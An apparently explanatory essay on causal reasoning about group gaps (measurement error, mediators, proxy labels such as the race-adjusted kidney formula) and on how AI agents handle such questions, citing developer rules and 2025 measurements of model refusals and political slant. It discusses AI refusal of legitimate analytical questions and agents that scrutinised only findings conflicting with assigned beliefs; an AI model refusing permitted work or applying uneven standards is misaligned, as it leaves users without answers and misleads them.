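Suppose test scores depend only on childhood circumstances, and two groups differ in average circumstances by one standard deviation. If a survey measures circumstances with a reliability of 0.7 within each group, adjustment removes 70% of the gap in scores and leaves 0.3 standard deviations. A careless analyst will attribute the remaining gap to the group itself, an error that always makes the disadvantaged group look worse.

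Other errors go in the opposite direction. Adjusting the pay gap between men and women for job title removes any part of the gap that comes from discrimination in promotion, because job title is a mediator. Health comparisons by national origin have a selection problem, since healthy people are more likely to migrate, so immigrants can look healthier than people who stayed in their home countries.

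The group label is also a proxy. Race in a medical record may stand for ancestry, skin colour, income, or how doctors treat someone. Until 2021, a standard American formula for kidney function multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, on the theory that they had more of a muscle by-product in their blood for reasons unrelated to their kidneys. A Black patient who would otherwise have scored 18 scored 20.9, which was too high to join the transplant waiting list because the cut-off was 20. The label predicted blood test results on average, but doctors could not learn from it why the results differed or whether the difference applied to a particular patient.

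"The effect of race" has no clear meaning until someone specifies a comparison. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that attributes such as race and sex cannot be causes in the sense that treatments are, because no experimenter can assign them. But researchers can assign what an employer perceives. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. Typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than typically Black names, which is an effect of names on employers. Some critics add that a name also signals social class, and that race can't be neatly separated from everything that goes with it. In 2014 Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed asking how much of a gap would remain if the groups had the same distribution of, say, childhood income. An agent should say which of these questions it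 has answered, including in disputes such as the one over police use of force.

### Refusal, uneven standards and one standard

The agent could refuse such questions. A refusal can't spread a false claim, and sometimes the data are insufficient to answer them. But refusing leaves the user with the raw gap and nobody to explain the confounding. A blanket refusal would also prevent the analyses that detect discrimination, because they use the same variables.

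Another option is to demand stronger evidence for conclusions that could harm a group. *Nature Human Behaviour* moved in this direction in 2022, when it published ethics guidance that lets editors request changes to, or reject, papers that could reasonably be perceived to undermine a group's rights or dignity. The editors argued that academic freedom has limits and that research can harm people who never took part in it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a related argument in the 1990s. He said that when the evidence is inconclusive, a prejudiced public will overrate findings that confirm its prejudice, and already disadvantaged people will be harmed.

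The psychologist Steven Pinker responded that he would no longer review for, publish in or cite the journal, because readers could not know whether its articles had been selected for truth or for political acceptability. For example, suppose two groups do not differ, and researchers run many studies comparing them. If a journal publishes results that favour the first group when they are at least 2 standard errors from zero, but requires 3 for results that favour the second, it will publish about 17 times as many false findings favouring the first group as the second. A reader who doesn't know about the two thresholds will think the research largely agrees that the first group comes out ahead.

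The third option, applying the same standard of evidence whichever way a finding points, is the best of the three for an agent's statements about what is true. Kitcher's concern about harm still matters when deciding what to do with a finding, how carefully to word it and whether to volunteer it. Under a single standard, some results will still need more caveats than others. In the test-score example, the known direction of the measurement error is a reason to doubt a finding against the disadvantaged group in particular. A reviewer can check for bias by swapping the group labels in the data and the prompt. If the agent raises confounding in only one version, it has the same fault as the agents that questioned only the results that conflicted with their assigned beliefs.

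### Developers' rules and measured behaviour

The leading developers' written rules are closest to the single standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, calls for an objective point of view by default and fair descriptions of significant views, particularly those with good evidence. It also calls for extra care about uncertainty where a mistake could have serious consequences. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says Claude should be even-handed on political topics but state clear evidence plainly even when it is unwelcome, and should scrutinize convenient conclusions at least as much as inconvenient ones. Neither document specifies how much evidence a causal claim about a group requires.

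Measurements of refusals and political lean are mostly of 2025 models, which newer ones have replaced. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing political sides. A Claude model graded the answers and rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about 3% of the requests and Llama 4 about 9%. Earlier that year, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate models' answers to 30 political questions. On more than half of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in most models' answers.

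An accurate answer can favour one side, so a perceived slant is not necessarily an error. These tests also graded essays and arguments, so a model could pass them and still apply uneven standards when it analyses data. Swapping the group labels in the data would test directly for uneven standards.
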